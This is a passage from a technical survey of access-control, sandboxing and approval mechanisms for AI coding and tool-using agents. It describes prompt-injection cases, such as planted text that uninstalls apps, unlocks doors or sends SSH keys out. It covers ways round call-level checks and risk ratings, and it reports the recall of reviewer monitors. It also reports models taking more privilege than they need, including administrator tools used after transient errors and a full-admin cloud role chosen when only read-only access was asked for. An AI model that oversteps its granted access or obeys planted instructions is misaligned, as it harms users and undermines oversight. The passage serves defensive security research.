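Attack success also has to be read together with task completion, because a policy that blocks everything stops every attack. *ActGov* (2026) tested policies written by several models. All kept attack success below 0.7%, but some let the agent finish far fewer tasks than others. On one benchmark, the agent completed 77% of tasks with no defence, 60% with a policy developed for that benchmark, and 10% with a policy developed for AgentDojo.

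### SEAgent's labels

Progent's rules check the arguments of one call at a time, but whether a call is dangerous can depend on what the agent has just read. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SEAgent, which brings mandatory access control to agents. SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases, tracks how information moves between them, and applies central rules written in a language modelled on SELinux's.

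| What has the label | Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | object it acts on | local, external, physical |
| Tool | action | read, write, execute |
| Tool | sensitivity | low, moderate, high |
| Tool output, database | privacy | general, personal |
| Tool output, database, agent | integrity | trusted, unfiltered |

For example, a tool that unlocks a front door gets the labels "physical", "execute" and "high". Its output is labeled "trusted" and "general" because it only reports whether the lock opened. An agent downloaded from an unverified source is labeled "unfiltered".

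Ji and colleagues think developers or service providers should assign the labels, since they know how their tools work. Benchmarks rarely supply that information, so for the experiments, OpenAI's o1 model proposed labels based on the tools' descriptions, and people then corrected them.

While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of users, agents, tool calls and databases. A tool call adds an arrow from the agent to the tool, the result adds an arrow back, and messages between agents add arrows too. Suppose a user asks one agent to read a new text message, and the message contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The first agent passes the instruction on, and the settings agent tries to call the uninstall tool. The settings agent never read the text message, but the graph connects that message to the call, so a rule can block the call.

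### Which calls SEAgent blocks

A SEAgent rule consists of a path through the graph, a condition on the labels along it, and a decision to allow, deny or ask the user. The researchers wrote four rules for their experiments, all of which deny:

| Information comes from | SEAgent blocks |
|---|---|
| an external tool with unfiltered output | write or execute calls to tools of moderate or high sensitivity |
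| a high-sensitivity tool that returns personal data | sending email |
| an unfiltered database | calls to any tool above low sensitivity |
| an unfiltered agent | calls to any tool above low sensitivity |

SEAgent checks its rules from most to least specific and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the call. This is the opposite of Progent's default, so a gap in the rules lets an attack through instead of interrupting the work. When a rule requires the user's approval, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent exception that overrides the original rule.

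SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' context after each request. Otherwise, a web search for one request could make SEAgent treat a later, unrelated photo request as an attack. When a new request depends on earlier information, a model selects the relevant entries from a stored history. SEAgent then restores those entries' text and their arrows in the graph, so an old web page still counts as untrusted.

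### SEAgent's results and costs

Ji and colleagues consider five kinds of attack. A malicious user can give harmful orders directly, or an attacker can plant text in a tool's output or in a database the agent searches. In systems with several agents, a malicious agent can misuse tools itself or persuade a trusted agent to misuse them. The persuaded agent is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

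They ran large tests on the two kinds that use planted text. On the InjecAgent benchmark, an unprotected agent carried out between 7% and 46% of attacks planted in tool output, depending on the attacker's goal, and between 50% and 80% of attacks planted in a database. On AgentDojo, it carried out 39%. An agent protected by SEAgent carried out none of the attacks on either benchmark.

A single case study covers malicious and manipulated agents. In it, a web browsing agent with a hidden instruction asked a smart lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocked the call because the browsing agent was unfiltered. SEAgent relies on separating users' contexts to stop malicious users, but this defense was not tested.

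Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent for false positives on API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools and no attacks. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both in the group that needed three or more tools, for a false positive rate of 5.13% in that group. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent both errors, but it would also let attackers reach the agent through Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

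False positives would probably be much more common in office work. The AgentDojo labels classify received email as external and unfiltered, and sending email as an execute action of moderate sensitivity. Under the first rule in the table, a user who asks the agent to read an email and reply to it gets a refusal. The researchers used AgentDojo only to measure protection, so they report a 0% attack success rate but no task completion rate.

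The rule checks took only 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. On API-Bank tasks with one tool, the component that manages stored history increased the average time from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds and token use by about 35%. Accuracy across all tasks fell from 73% to 68%, a drop the researchers consider modest, but on tasks with two tools it fell from 74% to 50%. In two tests with longer conversations between several agents, the component reduced token use by 32% and 39% because it passes on only the relevant parts of the history.

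### How accurate the labels are

The 0% attack success rate also depends on correct labels. To check the model's labels before correction, Ji and colleagues had o1 and human annotators independently label InjecAgent's 80 tools. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity, an attribute that all four rules use.

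That lower score reflects disagreements on six tools. For five of them, the model chose a higher sensitivity than people did, which would at worst cause unnecessary blocking. The sixth disagreement is more dangerous. The model labelled a tool that opens web pages as a low-sensitivity read, whereas people labelled it a moderate-sensitivity execute action because it could take the user to a phishing site. With the model's label, SEAgent would allow planted text to determine which page the tool opens.

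A general shell tool is hard to label, even for people, because one label has to cover every command. In the experiments, InjecAgent's shell tool was labelled local and its output general. Suppose an agent uses it to print the developer's SSH key and then emails the key to an attacker. The first rule doesn't apply because the shell isn't labelled external, and the second doesn't apply because its output isn't labelled personal, so SEAgent would allow the theft by default. The model had labelled the output personal, which would have triggered the second rule, but the human label replaced it.

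SEAgent's rules can also match a call's arguments, so an administrator could write rules for particular commands. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system whose rules can combine tool labels with arguments, the agent's identity and the session's history, but every check still happens before the command runs.

### What happens after the call

All these systems judge the command that the harness receives, not what the resulting process does. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) gives an example from a similar tool for coding agents. If an agent compiles a malicious program and runs it, the tool sees `gcc main.c -o main` and then `./main`, but nothing the program then does. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule against `git commit` won't catch a commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier.

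Even the exact-match rule for `npm test` lets anyone who can edit package.json choose which program runs. One version of Progent works as a proxy, which needs no change to the agent's code. But the proxy can't check tools built into the agent, so it can miss the shell call itself.

Checks on calls therefore work best when the call is the whole action, as with sending an email or making a payment. AgentDojo's tasks mostly involve such calls. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent with OpenHands, an agent for software development, but again on AgentDojo's tasks. The low attack success in these tests is good evidence that such checks protect an office assistant, but much weaker evidence that they protect a coding agent with a shell.

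The argument for checking calls anyway is that the harness has information about their purpose that the kernel lacks. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that a file write based on sound reasoning and one caused by a poisoned memory entry look identical to the kernel. Similarly, AgentBound's container could not stop the redirected cryptocurrency transfer, but a Progent rule that fixes the recipient would stop it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the underlying problem a semantic gap, in which people express a policy at one level of the system but can enforce it only at another.

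This is a good reason to use both kinds of check. *AgentKernel* proposes judging the call first, using information such as the agent's identity and where its inputs came from, to compute a list of permitted operations. The system then installs that list in the kernel before the tool's process starts, so the limits also cover its child processes. In the example job, the harness could recognise `npm test` and start it without a network connection, then start `npm install dayjs` with access only to the registry. Code hidden in the test script would run, but it couldn't send the developer's files anywhere.

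## Privileges the model declares in the tool call

A developer can write a rule for `npm test` in advance, but agents also run many commands that nobody planned for. For those, the model can describe its call in an extra field. Some fields declare a need, such as network access, and the harness uses them to choose the process's limits at launch. Others declare a risk level, such as "low" or "high", and the harness uses them to decide whether a person should see the call before it runs. A risk declaration doesn't change what the process can do once it is running.

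### Declaring a need in Codex

Codex's shell tool once had a field named `with_escalated_permissions`, which the model set to true to request a run outside the sandbox. OpenAI replaced it with `sandbox_permissions` so that the model could later ask for something in between, as the code change *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead* explains. Hurd, in *feat(core) Introduce Feature::RequestPermissions*, added that option in early 2026. Cunningham (2026), in *Clarify sandbox permission override helper semantics*, documents the three values the field can now take:

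| Value | What the model is asking for |
|---|---|
| `use_default` | run in the current sandbox, unchanged |
| `with_additional_permissions` | stay in the sandbox, with extra access for this command only |
| `require_escalated` | run outside the sandbox |

If the model omits the field, Codex assumes `use_default`, so an undeclared call gets the usual limits.

Here are simplified versions of the two calls for the test-and-download job. The default sandbox lets commands write in the workspace and blocks the network. The second call also needs to write to npm's cache, which is outside the workspace.

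```json
{
  "tool": "shell",
  "command": "npm test",
  "workdir": "/home/dev/code/shop",
  "sandbox_permissions": "use_default"
}

{
  "tool": "shell",
  "command": "npm install dayjs",
  "workdir": "/home/dev/code/shop",
  "sandbox_permissions": "with_additional_permissions",
  "additional_permissions": {
    "network": { "enabled": true },
    "file_system": { "write": ["/home/dev/.npm"] }
  },
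  "justification": "May I download dayjs, which the tests need?"
}
```

Codex turns the second call into an approval request. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the request can include the command, its working directory, a reason and, as an experimental feature, the extra permissions, with every path written out in full. The user can accept once, accept for the session, accept and add a rule for similar commands in future, decline, or cancel. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, such rules determine which commands may run outside the sandbox.

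An approved request adds to the default sandbox:

**effective privilege = default sandbox ∪ approved request**

The sign ∪ means union, so the process may do anything that either set permits. Unlike the intersection of ceiling and declaration, a union lets a declaration add privileges, so safety depends on whoever approves the declaration.

A command's privileges also depend on the default sandbox. The model can't use any of the three values to request less access than the default, so it can't give up a network connection that the tests don't need. If the developer had allowed the registry in the session's permission profile, the tests would have access to it whatever the model declared. Codex's standard workspace sandbox also lets commands read most of the disk, including SSH keys. Once the user approves network access for the download, code in the new package could read a key and send it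 out, unless the profile denies that read.

Codex includes instructions in the conversation that tell the model when to make a request. In the version that introduced `sandbox_permissions`, they list commands that need the network, write to protected folders or open a graphical program, as well as important commands that the sandbox has just blocked. They also tell the model to get approval for a destructive command, such as `rm` or `git reset`, that the user didn't ask for. In this last case, the model declares a need for privileges in order to report a risk. The instructions give it no separate way to ask for a review, so an `rm` that would have worked in the sandbox might run outside it once the user approves.

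Small mistakes in the code that handles these values can weaken security. Codex had a function named `requires_additional_permissions`, which returned true for `require_escalated` as well as for `with_additional_permissions`. Cunningham found that the name made security checks easy to misread. A programmer who changed the function to match its name could have let requests to leave the sandbox skip the approval prompt. Cunningham gave the broad and narrow meanings separate names and added tests for both, without changing Codex's behaviour.

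### Requests in Cursor and Zed

In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the model declares privileges in a list named `required_permissions`. The results of sandboxed commands include a note that suggests `["full_network"]` for network access, or `["all"]` for running outside the sandbox. A user copied this note into the bug report *Cursor in agents window can't access github via gh while it can*.

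Cursor's *Run Modes* describes how the editor handles a command that needs more access than the sandbox allows. In Auto-review mode, a classifier running on Cursor's servers reviews the command, and can first read files such as a script the command would run. If the classifier blocks the command and the agent still considers it justified, the editor asks the user to approve it. Allowlist mode has no classifier, so the editor asks the user to approve the command unless it is already on the user's allowlist. Run Everything mode has no sandbox, so the agent doesn't need to request more access.

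The download probably wouldn't need a declaration in Cursor, because the default list of permitted hosts includes npm's registry. That list also lets the tests reach the registry.

In the forum post *Clarifying the relationship between sandbox.json and required_permissions*, a user had denied all network access in the project's `sandbox.json` file. The agent could still request `["network"]`, and the user's approval then overrode the file. The user wanted a strict mode that would forbid such requests. Without one, the file determines when the agent has to ask, but doesn't limit what the user can approve. Cursor lets team administrators set policies that take precedence over local files.

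The bug report about GitHub shows what can happen when a harness ignores a declaration. The user found that the shell tool's definition in one of Cursor's windows didn't include `required_permissions`, so the harness silently removed the field and ran every command in the sandbox. The sandbox blocked GitHub's command-line tool from contacting its server. The tool reported an invalid login token, so the user and the agent spent about half an hour investigating a login problem that didn't exist. Dropping an unrecognised request is safe, but an error message would have saved them that time. Cursor's team supplied a setting that fixed the network access and acknowledged that the two windows enforce the sandbox differently.

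Zed's *Sandboxing* describes a more detailed set of requests in Zed, another code editor. The agent can ask for:

- named network hosts, or any host
- particular folders to write to, or almost unrestricted writing
- a run without the sandbox

The model must also give a reason, which appears in the approval prompt. The user can approve the request for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently.

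For the download, the agent could name `registry.npmjs.org` and the cache folder. Naming the host is useful because Zed's sandbox lets commands read most of the disk. A package with hidden code could read a private file but could send it only to the registry. Zed's Windows version can't limit access to specific hosts, so the agent has to request the whole network or none of it. Zed also stops sandboxed commands from writing to Git's internal files, even if the user approves unrestricted writing. This restriction no longer applies if the user approves a run without the sandbox.

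### Declaring a risk in OpenHands

OpenHands, the software-development agent that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent, can have the model rate the security risk of its tool calls. When a developer turns this on, OpenHands adds a required `security_risk` field to its tool definitions. Its documentation is inconsistent about whether read-only tools also get the field. The model fills in the field while it writes the call, and the harness stores the value with the proposed action. A component, `LLMSecurityAnalyzer`, later returns this value, so the rating needs no second call to a model.

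OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* lists the possible ratings as LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH and UNKNOWN. A separate confirmation policy determines which actions need the user's approval. `AlwaysConfirm` requires it for every action and `NeverConfirm` for none. `ConfirmRisky` requires it for actions rated at or above a threshold, which is HIGH unless the developer changes it. By default, it also requires approval for UNKNOWN actions, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The developer has to set both the analyzer and the policy, because adding an analyzer doesn't change which actions need approval.

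For the example job, the model might rate `npm test` LOW and `npm install dayjs` MEDIUM. Under the default threshold, both run without a prompt. The ratings don't narrow either command's sandbox, so if the tests contain malicious code, it gets the same access under a LOW rating as under a HIGH one.

The rating is also easy to influence. In OpenHands' own demonstration, the agent is told to print "hello world" and, in capital letters, to mark this as a high-risk action. This is a convenient way to trigger the prompt, but the rating then reflects the instruction rather than any danger in the command. Text in a web page or a code file could presumably lower a rating in the same way.

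OpenHands acknowledges that the model can be manipulated, and offers analyzers that use fixed rules instead. One matches known dangerous patterns, such as `rm -rf`. Another detects dangerous combinations, such as downloading a file and passing it straight to a program that executes it. A third component combines several analyzers by taking the highest rating:

**rating used = max(model's rating, rules' ratings)**

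If the model rates a command LOW and the pattern rules rate it HIGH, the harness treats it as HIGH. The model can therefore add an approval prompt but can't remove one that the rules require. This is a good design, but if the rules don't recognise an attack, a false LOW rating from the model would still let it through. The checks also run only in the agent's normal loop, so a program that calls OpenHands' `execute_tool` function directly bypasses them.

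Google's code editor Antigravity appears to have a simpler field. The forum report *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect* (2026) describes a true-or-false field named `SafeToAutoRun` that the model sets on each command. The user who wrote the report had chosen to run all commands automatically but still got a prompt for every one. A search of two of the application's main files found no code that reads the field, though another part of the program may well handle it. Google replied only that its engineers were investigating. If no part of the program reads the field, it had no effect in that version.

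### What the harness does with each value

The table lists Codex's and OpenHands' rules. The Codex rows are based on Cunningham's description of the code in March 2026 and OpenAI's current documentation. They cover the case where the sandbox is read-only or workspace-write, Codex doesn't consider the command dangerous, and no user or administrator rule applies to it.

| Harness | Declared value | Setting | Outcome |
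|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | `use_default`, or none | `on-request` | runs in the sandbox without a prompt |
| Codex | `with_additional_permissions` | `on-request` | asks for approval, then runs in the wider sandbox |
| Codex | `require_escalated` | `on-request` | asks for approval, then runs outside the sandbox |
| Codex | `use_default`, or none | `untrusted` | asks for approval, except for known-safe reads |
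| Codex | `use_default`, or none | `never` | runs in the sandbox without a prompt |
| Codex | either request for more | `untrusted` or `never` | Codex rejects the call |
| OpenHands | LOW or MEDIUM | `ConfirmRisky`, threshold HIGH | runs |
| OpenHands | MEDIUM | `ConfirmRisky`, threshold MEDIUM | asks for approval |
| OpenHands | HIGH or UNKNOWN | `ConfirmRisky`, either threshold | asks for approval |
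| OpenHands | any | `NeverConfirm` | runs |

Under Codex's `on-request` setting, `npm test` starts immediately, without network access. The download waits for approval. If the user accepts, npm can use the network and write to its cache, and the next command runs in the default sandbox again. If the user declines, npm never starts. A separate reviewer model can make this decision instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing the reviewer, which does not itself grant any permissions.

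If the model declares `use_default` because it doesn't foresee that the download needs a network connection, the command runs but fails with an error. The model can then repeat the call and request more access. Declaring too little access wastes some time but doesn't weaken the sandbox.

With the setting at `never`, the tests still run, but Codex rejects the request for network access. The agent has to work without the package or report that it can't finish. This is often the right setting for unattended jobs, because nobody is there to answer a prompt. The `granular` setting lets users keep some kinds of prompt and reject others automatically.

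OpenHands would run both commands under its default policy. Lowering the threshold to MEDIUM would make it wait for approval before running the download, but the approved download would have no tighter limits than under the default policy.

### Scripts and skills that the call starts

Approving a command also means approving the programs it starts. `npm install dayjs` can run an install script written by the package's author, and that script can start further programs. If the developer approves `require_escalated`, the whole chain runs outside the sandbox with the developer's privileges. The install script could then add a command to the developer's shell startup file, and that command would run every time the developer opened a terminal. With the narrower request in the example, the script could use the network and the cache but couldn't change that file.

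Operating systems can apply one set of limits to the whole chain of processes. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026) explains that on macOS Cursor uses Apple's Seatbelt, which restricts a command and all its subprocesses. The harness still has to pass the right limits to the operating system when it starts the process.

This becomes harder when a script has its own declaration. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. In Codex, a skill can declare the permissions its scripts need. Suppose a skill for adding packages includes a script, `add.sh`, and declares network access. The model runs the script through the shell tool with `use_default`. When the shell tries to start `add.sh`, Codex recognises it as part of the skill and asks the user to approve the skill's permissions.

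Bolin, in *feat: include sandbox config with escalation request*, describes a gap in this process that OpenAI closed in February 2026. An approval could let Codex rerun the script with more privilege, but it couldn't include the limits that should still have applied, so a script with no declared permissions could run without any sandbox. A script with declared permissions could lose its limits when Codex reran it or reused an approval from earlier in the session. In the example, the user would have approved network access for `add.sh`, but the script could also have received full access to the user's files.

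After the fix, each approval specifies whether the new process should run without a sandbox, in the current default sandbox or with a particular set of permissions. Codex had previously used an empty value for more than one of these, so "no special limits" could be treated as "no limits". Codex also keeps the limits when it reuses an earlier approval.

The fix initially gave a skill's script exactly the permissions it declared, which could be fewer than the default sandbox allowed. Bolin expected to change this so that the declared permissions would be added to the default ones, and OpenAI soon did so. Skill authors no longer have to list the permissions that every script needs, but they also can't use the declaration to give a script less access than other commands have.

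A similar mismatch can arise with a single file path. Suppose a user approves writing to `/foo/bar`. If the approval covered only the name, an agent that can already write to `/foo` could replace `bar` with a link to `/secret` and gain access to `/secret` instead. Zed prevents this by resolving all links before granting access and, on Linux, by holding the approved file or folder open so that its identity can't change. Zed can't guarantee this protection for files on a Windows drive used through Linux, though its developers couldn't exploit the weakness in tests.

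### How much weight to give the model's declaration

The best reason to let the model declare the privileges a command needs is that it has context about what the command is for. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report that even basic test and build steps often need unexpected privileges. A harness given only `npm test` can't easily determine whether this project's tests use a local database or download a browser. The model may have read the test files, and if its first attempt fails, it can use the error to correct the declaration. A risk rating can similarly catch a dangerous command that matches no pattern in a fixed list.

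The model can use this knowledge well only if it also knows the sandbox's limits. At first, Cursor's agent often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. Cursor then changed its tool results to show which restriction had blocked the command and, in some cases, to recommend asking for more access. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland say that the agent recovered much better and that its score on Cursor's internal benchmark rose significantly, but they give no figures.

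The case against relying on the declaration is that the sandbox is meant to restrict the model making it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues that training an agent to complete tasks puts pressure on it to treat approval as one more obstacle. Codex's instructions may have added to this pressure. The version that introduced `sandbox_permissions` told the model not to let the sandbox "deter you from attempting to accomplish the user's task", except when the approval setting was `never`. This instruction has a practical purpose, since an agent that gives up at every restriction is not very useful, but it makes the model a poor judge of whether it should have more access.

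The model may also have read hostile text, which can distort the permissions it requests and the reason it gives. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its aims could write a request that looks harmless. The approver should therefore give more weight to the command and the access it would receive than to the justification. The harness can enforce a limit on hosts or folders, but it can't enforce a promise that the command will only download a package.

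Declarations of need are therefore a better basis for setting privileges than risk ratings. Even if the model misrepresents why it wants to run `npm install dayjs`, a harness can restrict the process to the network access and cache folder that the user approved. A false LOW rating gives the harness no such limits to enforce, so a harness should use the model's risk ratings only to add checks to those its own rules require.

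## Requests for more privilege: how many are needed and who decides

The privileges a model declares it needs are a good basis for limits only if they roughly match what the task requires. Many models request more, particularly after an error. Each unnecessary request takes up someone's attention or gives a process access it doesn't need.

### Choosing the more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks in areas such as coding, databases and healthcare. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it alone. Three had ordinary privileges, and the other three had more than the task needed, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a validation step. Two judge models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient.

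The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, and a second call succeeded. The powerful tools worked the first time. The researchers counted a run as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried. In one run, a user asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool was briefly unavailable and returned a message to retry. The model instead called an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

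Six of the eleven models took excess privilege in more than 30% of tasks, with Qwen3-8B the highest at 64.9%. GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Errors caused much of the problem. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool only 5 times, but it switched to one 13 times after trying one ordinary tool and 35 times after trying two. More privilege was the wrong remedy because the errors had nothing to do with permissions.

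General safety training didn't stop models from taking more privilege than they needed. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, which made both much safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour. But one still took excess privilege in 62.5% of tasks, down from 68.8%, and the other's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request seems to be a different skill from choosing the narrowest tool for a legitimate one. Instructions to prefer minimal permissions and retry before escalating helped, but less after the ordinary tools had returned errors.

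Training for this specific behaviour worked better. The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen models on examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning. The basic reward was 1 for finishing with ordinary tools alone, 0.3 for trying all of them before escalating, and −1 for escalating early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0% of tasks, with almost no change in its general test scores. In both the training and the test, an ordinary tool fails once and then works, so part of the gain may come from learning to retry.

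The models in this study already had permission to use every tool, so the rates don't show how often an agent would make a request that needs approval. Newer models may also do better. But the behaviour also occurs in real work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

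### When the harness prompts the request

A harness can encourage excessive requests. In the 2026 bug report *Agent preemptively uses required_permissions*, a Cursor user had configured the sandbox to let commands read the folder where Maven, a Java build tool, stores downloaded packages. At first the agent read these files inside the sandbox without a prompt. Later in the session, after a Maven build had used wider permissions, the agent began requesting `["all"]`, permission to run outside the sandbox, whenever it inspected the folder. It did this on the first attempt, before the sandbox had blocked anything.

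A reply on Cursor's forum gave the likely cause. Cursor returned a message with every sandboxed command, suggesting a request for `["all"]` if the sandbox seemed to have caused a failure. A search that finds nothing also ends with an error code, which a model could easily mistake for a sign that the sandbox had blocked the command. The reply suggested starting a new session, which would reset the pattern, or adding the commands to the user's allowlist, which would stop the prompts but not the requests.

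Cursor had good reason to tell the model about permissions, since its agent used to repeat blocked commands without asking for more access. But it was a mistake to suggest requesting more access after every result. A safer harness would do so only when the sandbox has blocked something, and would name the one missing permission. Otherwise, the agent may request access it doesn't need, and a user who approves the request moves a harmless read outside the sandbox for no benefit.

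An agent also needs fewer requests when the sandbox fits the work well. If many routine actions need approval, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox first, for example by making a particular scratch folder writable. For the test-and-download job, a developer could make npm's cache writable at little risk, and the download would then need approval only for its network connection.

### People and approval fatigue

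People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they look at plans more closely.

More direct evidence comes from a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue made people worse, but most missed the danger even when they were fresh. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. That gap is too large to dismiss, even though the testers had less to lose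 than real users because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic was making the case for its reviewer.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

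A prompt usually shows a command but not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't judge it without reading the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

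To reduce the burden, harnesses let users choose how long an approval lasts. Approving `npm install dayjs` once covers a single download. Approving it for the session saves a prompt if the agent repeats the command, although the project may have changed by then. Approving it permanently creates a rule for future sessions, so the permission can outlast the task it was meant for.

A user who has approved the same request ten times may be tired of being asked, so the approvals don't establish that they want it approved permanently. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said they were concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. About a third of the practitioners surveyed said they had become less careful over time. The paper therefore advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. The safest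 default is for each approval to cover only one request, provided that the sandbox fits the work well enough to keep prompts rare.

### Rules that match the start of a command

A permanent approval is usually a fixed rule. Codex's prefix rules, which OpenAI describes as experimental, match the first words of a command, so the pattern `["npm", "install"]` matches `npm install dayjs` and every other command that begins with those two words. The rule can allow matching commands to run outside the sandbox, require a prompt, or forbid them. Codex may also propose a prefix when the model requests escalation, so users should check that the prefix isn't too broad before accepting it.

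Prefix rules are fast and predictable. Codex splits a simple combined command such as `git add . && rm -rf /` into two commands and checks each one, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't allow the deletion. If a command uses more complicated shell features, such as variables or wildcards, Codex checks the entire script as a single call to the shell.

But the first word may reveal very little about what a command does. `python` starts an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code the user or agent gives it, in the command or in a file. That code can delete files, read SSH keys, contact any host or start other programs. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` therefore lets the agent do almost anything the developer could do, and in Codex those commands run outside the sandbox. Rules for other interpreters, such as `node` and `ruby`, have the same effect.

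Such rules are common. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed all commands beginning with `python`. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and interpreter rules, which it considers essentially equivalent, at another 43%.

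OpenAI recommends longer prefixes, such as `["cargo", "test"]`, which runs a Rust project's tests, or `["pnpm", "run", "lint"]`, which runs a project's code-style check. These are much narrower than `["python"]`, but they still run code or scripts from the project, which the agent can edit. Claude Code is stricter when its automated reviewer is on. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness then ignores rules for interpreters and for package managers' run commands, because those rules would let the riskiest commands skip review. Prefix rules work best for commands whose words determine what they do, such as `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub.

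### A reviewing model

A second model can review requests in place of a person. It doesn't get tired, and unlike a prefix rule, it can compare a command with what the user asked for. Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code start with a reviewing model by default on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Codex's version, Auto-review, sends each eligible escalation request to a separate agent. According to OpenAI, this reviewer receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and outputs, and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can read files for more context, though it rarely does. If the reviewer refuses a request, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50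 reviews, end the main agent's turn. The user can override a refusal to allow one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks that retry too.

Anthropic's reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions, and the agent's prose because the agent might use it to argue for a bad decision. In its tests, adding this material made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. But without it, the reviewer can't always trace where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is trying to delete.

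OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting for its reviewer, and found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intent. Cursor uses small models for its reviewer, presumably to save time and money, and warns that the reviewer can allow actions it should block and block actions it should allow.

### What OpenAI's figures show

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues illustrated Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without a request. Of the 720 that had to run outside it, the reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four refusals the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720. The ratios would differ with another sandbox or kind of work.

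OpenAI also measured recall, the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer correctly refused:

| Synthetic test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running remote code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |

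OpenAI says that most of the additional misses in the last row were not very serious, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

OpenAI measured the 99% approval rate on requests that users had already approved, so it mainly shows that the reviewer seldom interrupts work that people would have allowed. The rate could be high because nearly all the requests were sound or because the reviewer was lenient. In Anthropic's experiment, people allowed most dangerous commands, so the reviewer's agreement with users is weak evidence of safety.

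The recall figures help to separate the two explanations, but only if they hold for real requests. Suppose that all seven refusals were correct and that recall is *r*. The expected number of dangerous requests among the 713 approvals is then:

**missed = 7 × (1 − r) / r**

The result depends heavily on recall:

| Assumed recall | Where the figure comes from | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|
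| 90.3% | OpenAI's synthetic overeager actions | about 1 |
| 83% | Anthropic's reviewer on real overeager actions | between 1 and 2 |
| 30% | Anthropic's reviewer on deliberately ambiguous tasks | about 16 |

The second and third rows use results from a different company's reviewer, so they illustrate the uncertainty and do not estimate Auto-review's errors. The 83% comes from only 52 actions Anthropic collected from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. The same reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The two tests cover different behaviour, but the gap is a reason to doubt that high recall on synthetic cases carries over to real ones.

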